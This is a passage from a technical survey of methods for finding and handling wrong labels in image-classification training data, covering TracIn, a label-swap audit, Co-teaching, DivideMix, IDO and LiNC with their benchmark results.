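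Influence scores estimate how much training on one sample z changed the loss on another, z′. TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), adds up the estimated changes during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) · ∇L(z′, θₜ)

Here θₜ are the network's weights at a saved checkpoint, ηₜ is the learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. When the gradients for z and z′ point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on z also lowers it on z′.

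Practitioners look for label errors by setting z′ = z, which gives the sample's self-influence, a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that self-influence is high for wrong labels because many similar samples help to lower an ordinary sample's loss, while a mislabelled sample has to lower its own. In the cluster with 20 wrong labels out of 100, a wrong label's gradient at the balance point was four times as large as a right one's, so its self-influence there is sixteen times as large.

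The original test of TracIn changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a trained model assigned the highest probability, which made the errors harder to detect than random ones. The textbook reports that TracIn retrieved the changed labels on CIFAR images much better than the older influence functions did.

TracIn needs a gradient for every sample at every checkpoint, so the checkpoints must have been saved during training. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that using checkpoints has an advantage over tracing every update, because identical samples get identical scores whichever batches they were in. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites the weakness that outliers with very large gradients get too much influence. That would give high scores to rare but correctly labelled samples. If only the final checkpoint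 is available, self-influence is close to zero for samples whose labels the model has fitted, because their loss and gradients are small.

### The label-swap audit

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses only a trained network and its training data, without checkpoints, verified labels or further training. Its label-swap audit, released in November 2026, discards the size of each sample's gradient and keeps its pattern.

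For a single input position, the gradient of a layer's weights is the outer product of two vectors: the activations entering the layer, which depend on the picture, and the error signal coming back from the output, which depends on the label. If the activations are (3, 1) and the error signal is (0.8, 0.2), the four products are 2.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.05. If fitting the label shrinks the error signal to a hundredth of its size, every product shrinks by the same factor and the shares stay the same.

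Real training also changes the activations and the direction of the error signal, so the pattern holds only approximately, though it holds better in earlier layers. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, auditing the last block of a vision transformer gave an AUROC of 0.919, and auditing the last four blocks gave 0.965.

The audit has four steps:

1. For sample i with label y, compute the gradient gᵢ(y) for selected weights in the last four blocks. Take absolute values and divide by their sum: qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁. Li and colleagues call this the gradient allocation.
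2. For each class c, average the allocations of the samples labelled c to get μ꜀. Leave sample i out when comparing it with its own class.
3. Find aᵢ, the class other than the recorded one whose average is most similar to qᵢ(yᵢ).
4. Relabel the sample as aᵢ, recompute its allocation and flag it if the fit improves, that is, if mᵢ(aᵢ) > mᵢ(yᵢ).

The fit is a margin between cosine similarities: mᵢ(y) = cos(qᵢ(y), μ_y) − max over c ≠ y of cos(qᵢ(y), μ꜀). A cat labelled "dog" combines a cat's activations with a dog's error signal, so it matches neither class's average well. Relabelling it "cat" makes both parts match the cat average. The rule needs no threshold because it compares two numbers for the same sample. The share of flagged samples estimates the noise rate, and aᵢ is the suggested correction.

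Li and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T, on data with human, web and synthetic label errors, in 22 settings with five runs each. They trained long enough to fit the wrong labels, and usually audited 5,000 training samples. On the "worst" CIFAR-10N labels, the networks had fitted 99% to 100% of the wrong labels, but the allocation margin still had an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96, against 0.73 to 0.76 for the loss, the gradient norm and self-influence. Across all 22 settings, the label-swap score averaged 0.949 and the loss 0.838.

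Both operations in the first step are necessary. Without the division, the AUROC on those labels fell from 0.965 to 0.784, and with signed gradients instead of absolute values it fell to 0.765.

The audit beats the plain loss only because the network has already fitted the errors. After two epochs on the same labels, the plain loss of ViT-S had an AUROC of 0.980, better than the audit's 0.965 at the end of training. Anyone who controls the training run can save an early checkpoint and use its loss, so the audit is for people who receive a finished model.

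Li and colleagues also retrained the networks without the flagged samples. The table compares their ViT-S results with those of confident learning, which needed four more training runs. All values are percentages.

| Labels | Wrong | Audit's estimate | Confident learning's estimate | Test accuracy before | After removing audit's flags | After removing confident learning's flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
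| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 8.3 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 91.0 | 95.6 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4 | 28.9 | 34.3 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3 | 19.2 | 34.7 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 78.9 |
| Food-101N | 19.2 | 13.1 | 19.8 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | 58.4 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 48.1 | 94.7 | 94.0 |

The audit's estimated error rate equals the true rate times recall divided by precision. On the "worst" labels, recall was 0.72 and precision 0.97, so the estimate was about three quarters of the true rate. The estimate is too low whenever the wrong labels that the audit misses outnumber the correct labels that it flags. Early in training, it can be too high. After two epochs on clean CIFAR-100 labels, the audit flagged 9% of the samples, mostly ones that the network had not yet learned.

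Removing the flagged samples raised accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random samples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain did not come from having a smaller training set.

In the 11 ViT-S settings, confident learning had a mean AUROC of 0.969 and the audit 0.958, a difference that could be chance. The audit's flags had a precision of 0.94, against 0.85 for confident learning. Auditing 5,000 samples took 14 seconds, while the four training runs took about 23 minutes. Average accuracy after retraining was nearly the same, at 90.2% for the audit and 90.3% for confident learning, but confident learning gave the more accurate model on all six sets with human or web labels, and the audit did so on four of the five sets with random errors.

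The audit did much better than confident learning on pair noise. When Li and colleagues moved 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 class to one similar class, the audit's AUROC was 0.935 and confident learning's was 0.691. Confident learning probably did worse because its models, trained on the other samples, learn the same one-way confusion between classes.

The audit often misses human errors that confuse similar classes. In CIFAR-100N, it found 54% of errors between broad groups of classes but only 28% of errors within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. Text was harder still, and the audit's AUROC averaged 0.723 over nine text-classification settings, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for other scores from the final model and 0.760 for TracIn with checkpoints. Li and colleagues did not compare the audit with SimiFeat, which uses a separate encoder.

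### Whether the model has fitted the label

The loss, AUM, TracIn and the label-swap audit all use a model trained on the label in question. Neighbour and prototype scores do too if their features come from that model, and this makes them less accurate even when the label errors are accidental. With ViT-S features on the "worst" labels, where the true noise rate was 39%, a vote among ten neighbours estimated it at 45% after two epochs and 9% after forty. By then, training had moved the mislabelled pictures in among the pictures whose label they shared, and the nearest other class in feature space was the true class for at most 8% of the wrong labels in any setting that Li and colleagues tested.

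Confident learning scores each sample with a model that was not trained on that sample's label, but the model is still trained on the labels of other samples. Scattered errors in those labels have little effect on it, but poisoned samples usually share a pattern, which the model can learn from some of them and apply to the rest.

Labels in the dataset cannot change a frozen encoder's features, but wrong labels still count in the neighbour vote and shift the class averages. When Dey and Islam ran the same neighbour check on a label-only backdoor, it performed close to chance on the poisoned network's features and far better on a frozen encoder's. An attacker who alters images can change even a frozen encoder's features, and a neighbour check can detect a clean-label poison only if its features lie among samples of another class.

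## From scores to two groups, and training on both

A score only ranks the samples, so a practitioner still has to decide which labels to use in training. The simplest rule is to trust the labels of a fixed percentage of the samples, starting with those ranked cleanest.

### Keeping a fixed share of each batch

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For every batch of 128 samples, each network computes all the losses and passes the samples with the lowest losses to the other network, which trains on those alone. The share passed on depends on the epoch T:

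R(T) = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1)

Here τ is the noise rate. If half the labels are wrong, each network passes on 95% of the batch in the first epoch, 75% in the fifth and 50% from the tenth onwards. Training on nearly the whole batch at the start does little harm because the networks have not yet begun to memorise wrong labels, and the share shrinks before they do.

If a single network selected its own samples, its mistakes would grow. If it gives a mislabelled picture of a truck a low loss, it trains on that picture, which lowers the loss further, so it selects the picture again. Two networks with different starting weights make partly different mistakes, so one is likely to reject a wrong label that the other accepted.

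Han and colleagues compared Co-teaching with a version of MentorNet in which one network trains on its own low-loss samples. On CIFAR-10 with 45% pair noise, Co-teaching reached a test accuracy of 72.6% and MentorNet reached 58.1%. With 50% symmetric noise, the results were closer, at 74.0% and 71.1%. Ordinary training reached about 49% in both cases.

The formula requires the noise rate, which Han and colleagues assumed they knew. They also tested other values of τ on MNIST. The table gives test accuracy in percent for final drop rates expressed as multiples of the true noise rate.

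| Noise | 0.5 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% pair | 66.7 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |
| 50% symmetric | 75.9 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| 20% symmetric | 94.9 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |

Dropping somewhat more samples than there are wrong labels works better than dropping the same number. If the numbers are equal, a correctly labeled sample is dropped for every wrong label that stays in. Dropping 25% more removes many of the remaining errors, but under heavy noise, dropping 50% more leaves too little data to learn from.

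Sun and colleagues object that the rule assumes the same noise rate in every batch. If 20% of labels are wrong, a batch of 128 has about 26 wrong labels on average, but a few batches in every hundred have 35 or more. Dropping 26 samples from such a batch leaves at least nine wrong labels, even if the ranking is perfect.

### Fitting two curves to the losses

A mixture model estimates the noise rate and the cut from the losses themselves. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, compute the loss of every training sample after each epoch and describe the losses by the density

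p(ℓ) = λ₁ p(ℓ | 1) + λ₂ p(ℓ | 2)

Group 1 has the lower average loss and supposedly contains the clean samples. λ₁ and λ₂ are the two groups' shares of the samples and add up to one, and p(ℓ | k) is the distribution of losses in group k. If the distributions are Gaussian, each has a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ.

Fitting the curves would be easy if the groups were known, and assigning samples to groups would be easy if the curves were known. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two problems. The expectation step keeps the curves fixed and computes the probability that each sample belongs to each group:

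γₖ(ℓᵢ) = λₖ p(ℓᵢ | k) / [λ₁ p(ℓᵢ | 1) + λ₂ p(ℓᵢ | 2)]

The maximisation step keeps these probabilities fixed and updates the curves, counting each sample towards a group in proportion to γ:

- μₖ = Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)
- σₖ² = Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ) (ℓᵢ − μₖ)² / Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)
- λₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ γₖ(ℓᵢ)

Take six samples with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.2. Suppose the algorithm starts with means of 0.2 and 2.0, standard deviations of 0.5 and equal shares. The expectation step puts the three lowest losses in the low group and the two highest in the high group, each with a probability above 0.99. The loss of 0.9 has a 0.19 probability of belonging to the high group.

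The maximisation step moves the means to 0.35 and 1.90, reduces the standard deviations to 0.30 and 0.37, and estimates that 37% of the samples are in the high group. With these curves, the sample at 0.9 has a probability of 0.06 of being in the high group, which falls to 0.001 after another round. The fit now classes four samples as clean and two as noisy. The final γ is called the posterior probability, and a practitioner can split the samples at any chosen value of it.

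Researchers disagree about which curve to use. Arazo and colleagues point out that clean losses cluster near zero, which a symmetric Gaussian fits badly. They divide the losses by the largest one and fit beta curves, which can skew in either direction. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels redrawn at random, the beta mixture separated clean from noisy samples with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the Gaussian mixture. The trained network's accuracy was 86.6% with the beta mixture and 83.5% with the Gaussian. But Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) used Gaussians in *DivideMix* because they found that the beta mixture tends to produce flat curves and fails under asymmetric noise.

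Training can also use the posterior directly, without a threshold. Arazo and colleagues train the network on a blend of each sample's recorded label and the network's own prediction, weighting the prediction by the sample's probability of being noisy. When they instead used fixed weights for every sample, 0.8 for the label and 0.2 for the prediction, final accuracy at 80% noise dropped from 86.6% to 74.6%.

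Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning*, use the mixture to limit how much any one sample can influence the network. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the predicted probability p of the recorded label has size 1/p, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 100 when p is 0.01. A limit of 10 leaves the first gradient unchanged and cuts the second to 10. They refit the mixture's two Gaussians at each training step and choose the limit that keeps the average gradient of the noisy samples at a preset multiple of the average for the clean ones. Across five kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 74.0%, compared with 60.4% for a fixed limit.

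### How DivideMix works

DivideMix combines the mixture model with Co-teaching's exchange between two networks and also trains on the suspect samples. Many later methods use the same design.

Both networks first warm up by training on all the recorded labels with ordinary cross-entropy. The warm-up lasts 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100, long enough to learn the shared patterns. Under asymmetric noise, the networks start to fit wrong labels even during the warm-up and become overconfident, so most losses are close to zero and the mixture can hardly separate the samples. For this kind of noise, Li and colleagues subtract the entropy of the prediction, H = −Σ p꜀ ln p꜀, from the loss. A prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33, and one of 0.6 and 0.4 has 0.67, so subtracting the entropy penalises confident predictions and spreads the losses out.

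After the warm-up, the algorithm divides the data afresh at the start of every epoch. It fits two Gaussians to each network's losses on the whole training set and computes wᵢ, the posterior probability that sample i belongs to the low-loss group. Samples with wᵢ of at least 0.5 keep their labels, and the rest are treated as unlabelled. At the highest noise rate tested, 90%, the threshold is 0.6. Each network then trains on the division made from the other network's losses, for the same reason as in Co-teaching. The networks remain different because they have different starting weights, divisions and batch orders.

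The labelled group still contains errors, so the algorithm refines its labels. It averages the network's predictions over two randomly cropped or flipped copies of the picture to get p, then blends p with the recorded label y:

ȳ = w y + (1 − w) p

Suppose a truck is mislabeled "automobile", w is 0.6, and the network predicts 0.9 for "truck" and 0.1 for "automobile". The blended label is 0.64 "automobile" and 0.36 "truck". The algorithm then sharpens it by squaring both numbers and rescaling them to sum to one, which gives 0.76 and 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, the recorded label always has at least half the weight before sharpening, so refinement can reduce the weight of a wrong label in the trusted group but never give another class more weight.

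For the unlabelled group, the algorithm replaces each recorded label with an estimate. It averages the predictions of both networks over the two copies and sharpens the result.

The last stage is MixMatch, the semi-supervised method mentioned earlier. It blends every sample with a random partner from either group, mixing both the pictures and the labels. The sample itself always has at least half the weight. The training loss is the sum of three terms:

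L = L_labelled + λᵤ L_unlabelled + L_balance

The first term is cross-entropy on blends built around labelled samples, and the second is squared error on blends built around unlabelled ones. The third discourages the network from assigning every sample to one class. Li and colleagues chose λᵤ between 0 and 150 using a small validation set, with higher values for heavier noise and more classes.

DivideMix sets λᵤ to zero for CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric or 40% asymmetric noise, and for Clothing1M and WebVision. Even then, the suspect pictures are still used in training because they are mixed into the labelled blends. DivideMix therefore keeps every picture in training, including any poisoned ones.

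### Which parts of DivideMix matter

Li and colleagues removed one part at a time. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over the last ten epochs. For symmetric noise, the noise rate is the share of labels redrawn at random from all the classes, including the right one, so "80%" on CIFAR-10 means about 72% of labels are wrong.

| Version | CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | CIFAR-100, 90% symmetric |
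|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DivideMix | 95.7 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 76.9 | 31.0 |
| Only one of the two networks used for testing | 95.0 | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.8 | 29.2 |
| One network trained on its own division | 94.8 | 92.2 | 90.6 | 74.1 | 27.2 |
| No label refinement | 95.5 | 92.7 | 86.3 | 76.4 | 26.3 |
| No averaging over altered copies | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 26.4 |
| One network, own division, original MixMatch | 93.5 | 89.1 | 85.2 | 72.4 | 23.7 |

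With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, removing any one part lowers accuracy by less than a point. Label refinement matters most when the split is poor. Removing it lowers accuracy by 5.8 points under asymmetric noise and by 4.7 points with 90% noise on CIFAR-100.

Exchanging divisions between the two networks helps less than its prominence in the design suggests. Part of the benefit of two networks comes from averaging their predictions at test time, so isolating the effect of the exchange requires comparing a single network trained on its own division with a single network from the full method. The difference is 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 with light noise, 0.8 under asymmetric noise and 2.0 in the hardest setting.

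None of these tests removes the split itself or discards the suspect samples. Sun and colleagues tested discarding with their own method, on a CIFAR dataset where some pictures belong to none of the labelled classes. When they discarded the suspect samples that did belong to one of the classes, accuracy was 59.6% under 50% symmetric noise and 60.2% under 40% asymmetric noise. Using those samples as unlabelled data instead raised accuracy by 2.2 and 2.5 points, to 61.8% and 62.7%.

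They also compared four ways of making the cut with the same score.

| Cut | 50% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|
| Preset share | 59.9 | 57.7 |
| Gaussian mixture | 60.6 | 59.8 |
| Mean score as threshold | 60.9 | 60.1 |
| Separate threshold for each class | 62.7 | 63.1 |

The mixture was no better than cutting at the mean, and adjusting the threshold by class helped more than either. According to *XMix* (2026), a single mixture for all classes can select too many samples from some classes and too few from others, and it becomes less accurate as noise increases. *XMix* recovers some of the missing clean samples by searching the nearest neighbours of samples the mixture has already accepted. *HamBR* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which samples with wrong labels end up in the clean group because they lie near a class boundary or because the network confidently agrees with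 the label.

The threshold on the posterior can also matter a great deal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, ran DivideMix with a pretrained network on CIFAR-100. With 60% symmetric noise, accuracy was between 79.6% and 81.1% for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, but only 29.8% at 0.9, probably because too few samples kept their labels. The best threshold was 0.1 for symmetric noise and 0.5 for 40% asymmetric noise.

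### Counting mismatches instead of measuring loss

DivideMix uses the loss from a single moment, so its split gets worse if the networks begin to memorise. Zhang and colleagues replace the loss with a count. After each epoch, a sample's count goes up by one if the network's prediction differs from the recorded label. If a truck is mislabelled "automobile" and the network predicts "truck" for 30 epochs before memorising the wrong label, the count stays at 30 even though the loss drops to almost nothing.

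They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each score separated right from wrong labels. The values are AUROC.

| Noise | Score | Epoch 20 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% symmetric | Loss | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 60% symmetric | Mismatch count | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 40% asymmetric | Loss | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 40% asymmetric | Mismatch count | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
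| 40% instance-dependent | Loss | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 40% instance-dependent | Mismatch count | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Summing the loss over all epochs also delays the effect of memorisation, but it worked less well in their method than the count. With 40% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-100, final accuracy was 72.6% using the current loss, 79.1% using the summed loss and 83.4% using the count. If the network briefly forgets a clean sample, the count rises by only one, but the loss has no upper limit, so one large value can dominate the sum.

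The method, called IDO, fits a separate two-part beta mixture to the counts in each class, because every sample in a hard class tends to have a higher count. The mixture gives c, the probability that a sample is clean, and a measure of difficulty:

d = c · F₁ + (1 − c) · (1 − F₂)

F₁ and F₂ are the shares of the clean and noisy curves that lie below the sample's count. If a sample is almost certainly clean and its count is below 90% of the clean curve, its difficulty is about 0.1. A sample between the two curves, with c = 0.5, F₁ = 0.95 and F₂ = 0.05, has a difficulty of 0.95.

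IDO uses these numbers as weights, so it needs no threshold. The training loss for each sample is the sum of three terms. The first is cross-entropy on the recorded label, weighted by c. The second trains the network towards its own prediction and is weighted by 1 − c. The third penalises different predictions for two altered copies of the picture and is weighted by d. Removing the last two terms lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 57.7% on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise.

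The procedure needs only one network. Zhang and colleagues start from a pretrained network and train normally for five epochs to collect the first counts. They go back to the checkpoint chosen by the Label Wave rule and train it for ten epochs with the weighted loss, updating the counts as they go. An epoch took 121 seconds, compared with 457 for DivideMix.

After five epochs, though, a count can only be a whole number from zero to five, which leaves many samples tied. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method weakens when more than 90% of labels are wrong, because one group then greatly outnumbers the other. The same imbalance, with the groups reversed, occurs when almost all the labels are right.

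### A middle group for doubtful samples

Sorting samples into clean and noisy leaves no group for those that are correctly labelled but difficult. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, August 2026), a method for medical images, adds a third group for them.

LiNC gives each sample a trust value α between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and trains on a blend of the recorded label and the network's prediction, with weights α and 1 − α. Gradient descent adjusts α along with the network. The gradient for α is

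∂L/∂α = −ln p_y − H(p)

where p_y is the predicted probability of the recorded label and H(p) is the entropy of the whole prediction. Trust therefore falls when the loss exceeds the entropy and rises when it is lower, apart from a small constant pull towards zero. If the network predicts 0.9 "truck" and 0.1 "automobile", the entropy is 0.33. The label "truck" has a loss of 0.11, so its trust rises, and "automobile" has a loss of 2.30, so its trust falls quickly.

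The comparison allows for uncertain predictions. If the network predicts 0.5 "truck", 0.4 "automobile" and 0.1 "deer", the entropy is 0.94. The label "automobile" has a loss of 0.92, slightly below the entropy, so trust in it rises a little even though it is not the top prediction. The label "deer" has a loss of 2.30, so trust in it still falls.

After five epochs, LiNC fits three Gaussians to the trust values and treats them as noisy, ambiguous and clean groups. It changes labels only in the group with the lowest trust. For five epochs it uses the network's full prediction as the label, and for the rest of training it uses the top class. In early trials with two groups, Moturu and colleagues found that the method changed many correct labels. *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data* (2026) also uses a middle group for difficult samples, but fits its three Gaussians to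 losses.

On a set of organ scans with 20% symmetric noise, the trust values had an AUROC of 0.984, compared with 0.865 for AUM and 0.855 for EL2N. Across ten medical datasets with 50% symmetric noise, LiNC raised average accuracy after 70 epochs from 58.8% to 80.2%.

Most of this gain comes from preventing late memorisation. When Moturu and colleagues compared the best epoch of each run instead of the last, LiNC's advantage, averaged over all noise rates, was only 1.3 points. Someone with enough verified samples to stop training at the right time would therefore gain little from LiNC. Moturu and colleagues tested only symmetric noise, and they warn that a systematic error repeated throughout the data can lead the network to predict the wrong labels.

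A three-part mixture always produces three groups, even when the data contain no errors. On one dataset of tissue images with 10% noise, LiNC lowered final accuracy from 95.4% to 91.5%, and Moturu and colleagues think the forced third group may be part of the reason. Fang and colleagues also used a Gaussian mixture instead of a preset threshold to identify the noisy group, and their low precision at 5% noise shows that this can be unreliable when errors are uncommon.

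### When corruption is rare

Much of the difficulty with rare corruption follows from Bayes' rule. For a sample with score s,

P(corrupt | s) / P(clean | s) = [P(corrupt) / P(clean)] × [p(s | corrupt) / p(s | clean)]

The left side is the posterior odds that a sample is corrupt. The right side is the prior odds, which depend on how common corruption is, times the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the score is for a corrupted sample than for a clean one. A sample is more likely corrupt than clean when this product exceeds one. If 40% of samples are corrupt, the prior odds are 2 to 3, so the ratio must exceed 1.5. If 0.5% are corrupt, the prior odds are 1 to 199, so the ratio must exceed 199.

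The starting curves from the earlier example illustrate the consequence. Clean losses have a mean of 0.2 and corrupted losses a mean of 2.0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose the defender knows the curves and the share of corruption exactly.

| Share corrupted | Likelihood ratio needed | Lowest loss flagged | Corrupted samples missed | Clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 1.16 | 4.6% | 2.8% |
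| 5% | 19 | 1.51 | 16% | 0.44% |
| 0.5% | 199 | 1.84 | 37% | 0.05% |

The scores are equally informative in all three rows. When corruption is rare, the threshold has to be higher, because otherwise most of the flagged samples would be clean. More than a third of the corrupted samples then go undetected.

A defender can keep the threshold low and accept the false alarms. In a training set of 50,000 samples, 250 of them corrupted, a false alarm rate of 2% discards about 1,000 clean samples. Even if the detector finds all 250 corrupted samples, four out of five discarded samples are clean. Losing 2% of the clean data may be worth it to remove a poison, although the lost samples are likely to be the rare and difficult ones.

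A posterior threshold of 0.5 is appropriate when missing a corrupted sample is as bad as discarding a clean one. That is reasonable for accidental errors, where one more wrong label among thousands changes little. But if missing a poisoned sample is 100 times as bad as discarding a clean one, the likelihood ratio needed to discard a sample at 0.5% corruption drops from 199 to about 2.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the mixture has separated corrupted samples from clean ones. Suppose the 50,000 samples include 2,000 difficult clean ones with losses similar to those of the 250 corrupted ones. The high-loss curve then describes 2,250 samples, of which 11% are corrupted, and a high posterior mainly indicates that a sample is difficult. Fitting a separate mixture to each class helps if all 250 corrupted samples have the same recorded label. In a dataset with 5,000 clean samples per class,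 they make up nearly 5% of that class, and the ratio needed falls from 199 to 20. If they are spread evenly over 100 classes, each class has two or three, too few to fit a curve to.

A fixed share per batch also works badly at this corruption rate. A batch of 128 contains 0.64 corrupted samples on average, and about half of all batches contain none. Even with a perfect ranking, dropping the highest-loss sample from each of the 391 batches in an epoch would remove only about 185 of the 250 corrupted samples, along with about 206 clean ones.

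Arazo and colleagues warn that when almost no labels are wrong, the losses do not form two groups, so their method sometimes replaces a correct label with a wrong prediction. On CIFAR-100 with its original labels, training on blended images and labels gave a final accuracy of 74.4% without any correction and 66.2% with the mixture-based correction.

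## How well the split works on ordinary label errors

When label errors are random, splitting the training set recovers most of the accuracy lost by training on every recorded label. When the errors were made by people, the gains vary more, and some methods do worse than training on every label.

### Random errors

*Jump-teaching* (Ji, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared plain training with several selection methods, including a new one that needs only one network. It found that a network's selections differ more from its own earlier selections than from those of a second network trained alongside it, so the new method trains on the samples the same network selected one epoch earlier. The new method processes about 4,070 pictures a second, compared with 4,160 for plain training and 1,810 for Co-teaching.

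In *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise*, Fan and Li report higher accuracy after adding a component called TRACE to existing methods. DivideMix uses one number to weigh the recorded label against the network's prediction, while TRACE scores the two separately, so a sample gets little weight if neither is reliable. TRACE's best results come from adding it to ANNE, a 2025 method that selects clean samples using nearest neighbours and eigenvectors.

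The table gives test accuracy in percent under symmetric noise. The first three rows are from Ji and colleagues and the last is from Fan and Li, who used a slightly different 18-layer network.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 84.6 | 62.4 | 27.3 | 56.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |
| Co-teaching | 89.9 | 67.3 | 28.1 | 61.8 | 34.7 | 7.5 |
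| Jump-teaching | 94.8 | 92.2 | 84.1 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 40.0 |
| ANNE with TRACE | 97.4 | 96.6 | 95.9 | 81.2 | 78.8 | 74.2 |

The gain over plain training depends on when that training stops. For CIFAR-10 with 50% noise, *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (Feng, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) lists plain training at 79.4% accuracy, 17 points above the figure in the table. The higher figure is probably from the best epoch and the lower one from the end of training, after the model has memorised the wrong labels. DivideMix gains about 15 points over the higher figure and 32 over the lower.

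### Human and web errors

Fan and Li also tested an 18-layer network on human labels, taking some of the older methods' results from earlier work.

| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9.0% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, one worker (17.2%) | CIFAR-10N, worst (40.2%) | CIFAR-100N (40.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 88.8 | 83.8 | 67.7 | 47.8 |
| Co-teaching | 89.9 | 87.8 | 62.3 | 40.5 |
| DivideMix | 93.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 55.2 |
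| ANNE | 96.2 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 66.0 |
| ANNE with TRACE | 96.8 | 96.2 | 93.5 | 66.6 |

ANNE with TRACE gains 8 points over plain training on the majority-vote labels and 26 on the "worst" ones. Co-teaching loses 5 points on the "worst" labels and 7 on CIFAR-100N. The leading methods now score so similarly that their ranking matters little. NegScale, another 2026 method, matches ANNE with TRACE on the "worst" labels and is 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100N.

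Human labels can be much cleaner than these. For CIFAR-10H, annotators gave about 51 labels to each CIFAR-10 test picture. Li and colleagues drew one of these labels at random for each picture to test their label-swap audit, and only 5.1% of the drawn labels were wrong.

The next table compares plain training with the best selection result on datasets collected from the web. The figures are from Sun and colleagues, except those for Clothing1M. For that dataset, the plain training figure is from Feng and colleagues, and the selection figure is Fan and Li's result for DivideMix with TRACE. The fine-grained row averages results over three sets of aircraft, bird and car pictures.

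| Dataset | Wrong labels | Network | Plain training | Selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-10N | 8% | VGG-19 | 79.4 | 86.2 | 6.8 |
| Food-101N | about 20% | ResNet-50 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 3.5 |
| Fine-grained sets | at least 25% | ResNet-50 | 61.9 | 87.1 | 25.2 |
| Clothing1M | about 38% | ResNet-50 | 69.0 | 77.6 | 8.6 |
| Mini-WebVision, 50 classes | unknown | Inception-ResNet-v2 | not reported | 82.6 | |

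The gain doesn't depend only on the noise rate. One likely reason for the small gain on Food-101N is that it has about 3,000 pictures per class, compared with about 90 to 135 in the fine-grained sets, so many right labels already outweigh the wrong ones. On Clothing1M, using a set of verified labels can raise accuracy further. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) reports 80.2% for a method that uses one.

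### Why human errors are harder to separate

ANNE with TRACE reaches 78.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise but only 66.6% on CIFAR-100N, where fewer labels are wrong but the errors are human. Under 40% pair noise it reaches 67.2%, almost the same as on CIFAR-100N. Some of the gap between symmetric noise and human labels may come from images with more than one defensible label, but human errors are also concentrated near the boundaries between classes, where correct labels are hard to learn too.

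Feng and colleagues explain how noise can reverse the majority there. Suppose people label 30% of trucks as automobiles and 10% of automobiles as trucks. Among clear pictures of trucks, 70% still have the right label. But in a group of blurred pictures where 55% show trucks and the rest show automobiles, the share labelled "automobile" is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.57, so most of the labels say "automobile" although most of the pictures show trucks. The small-loss rule would then favour the wrong labels.

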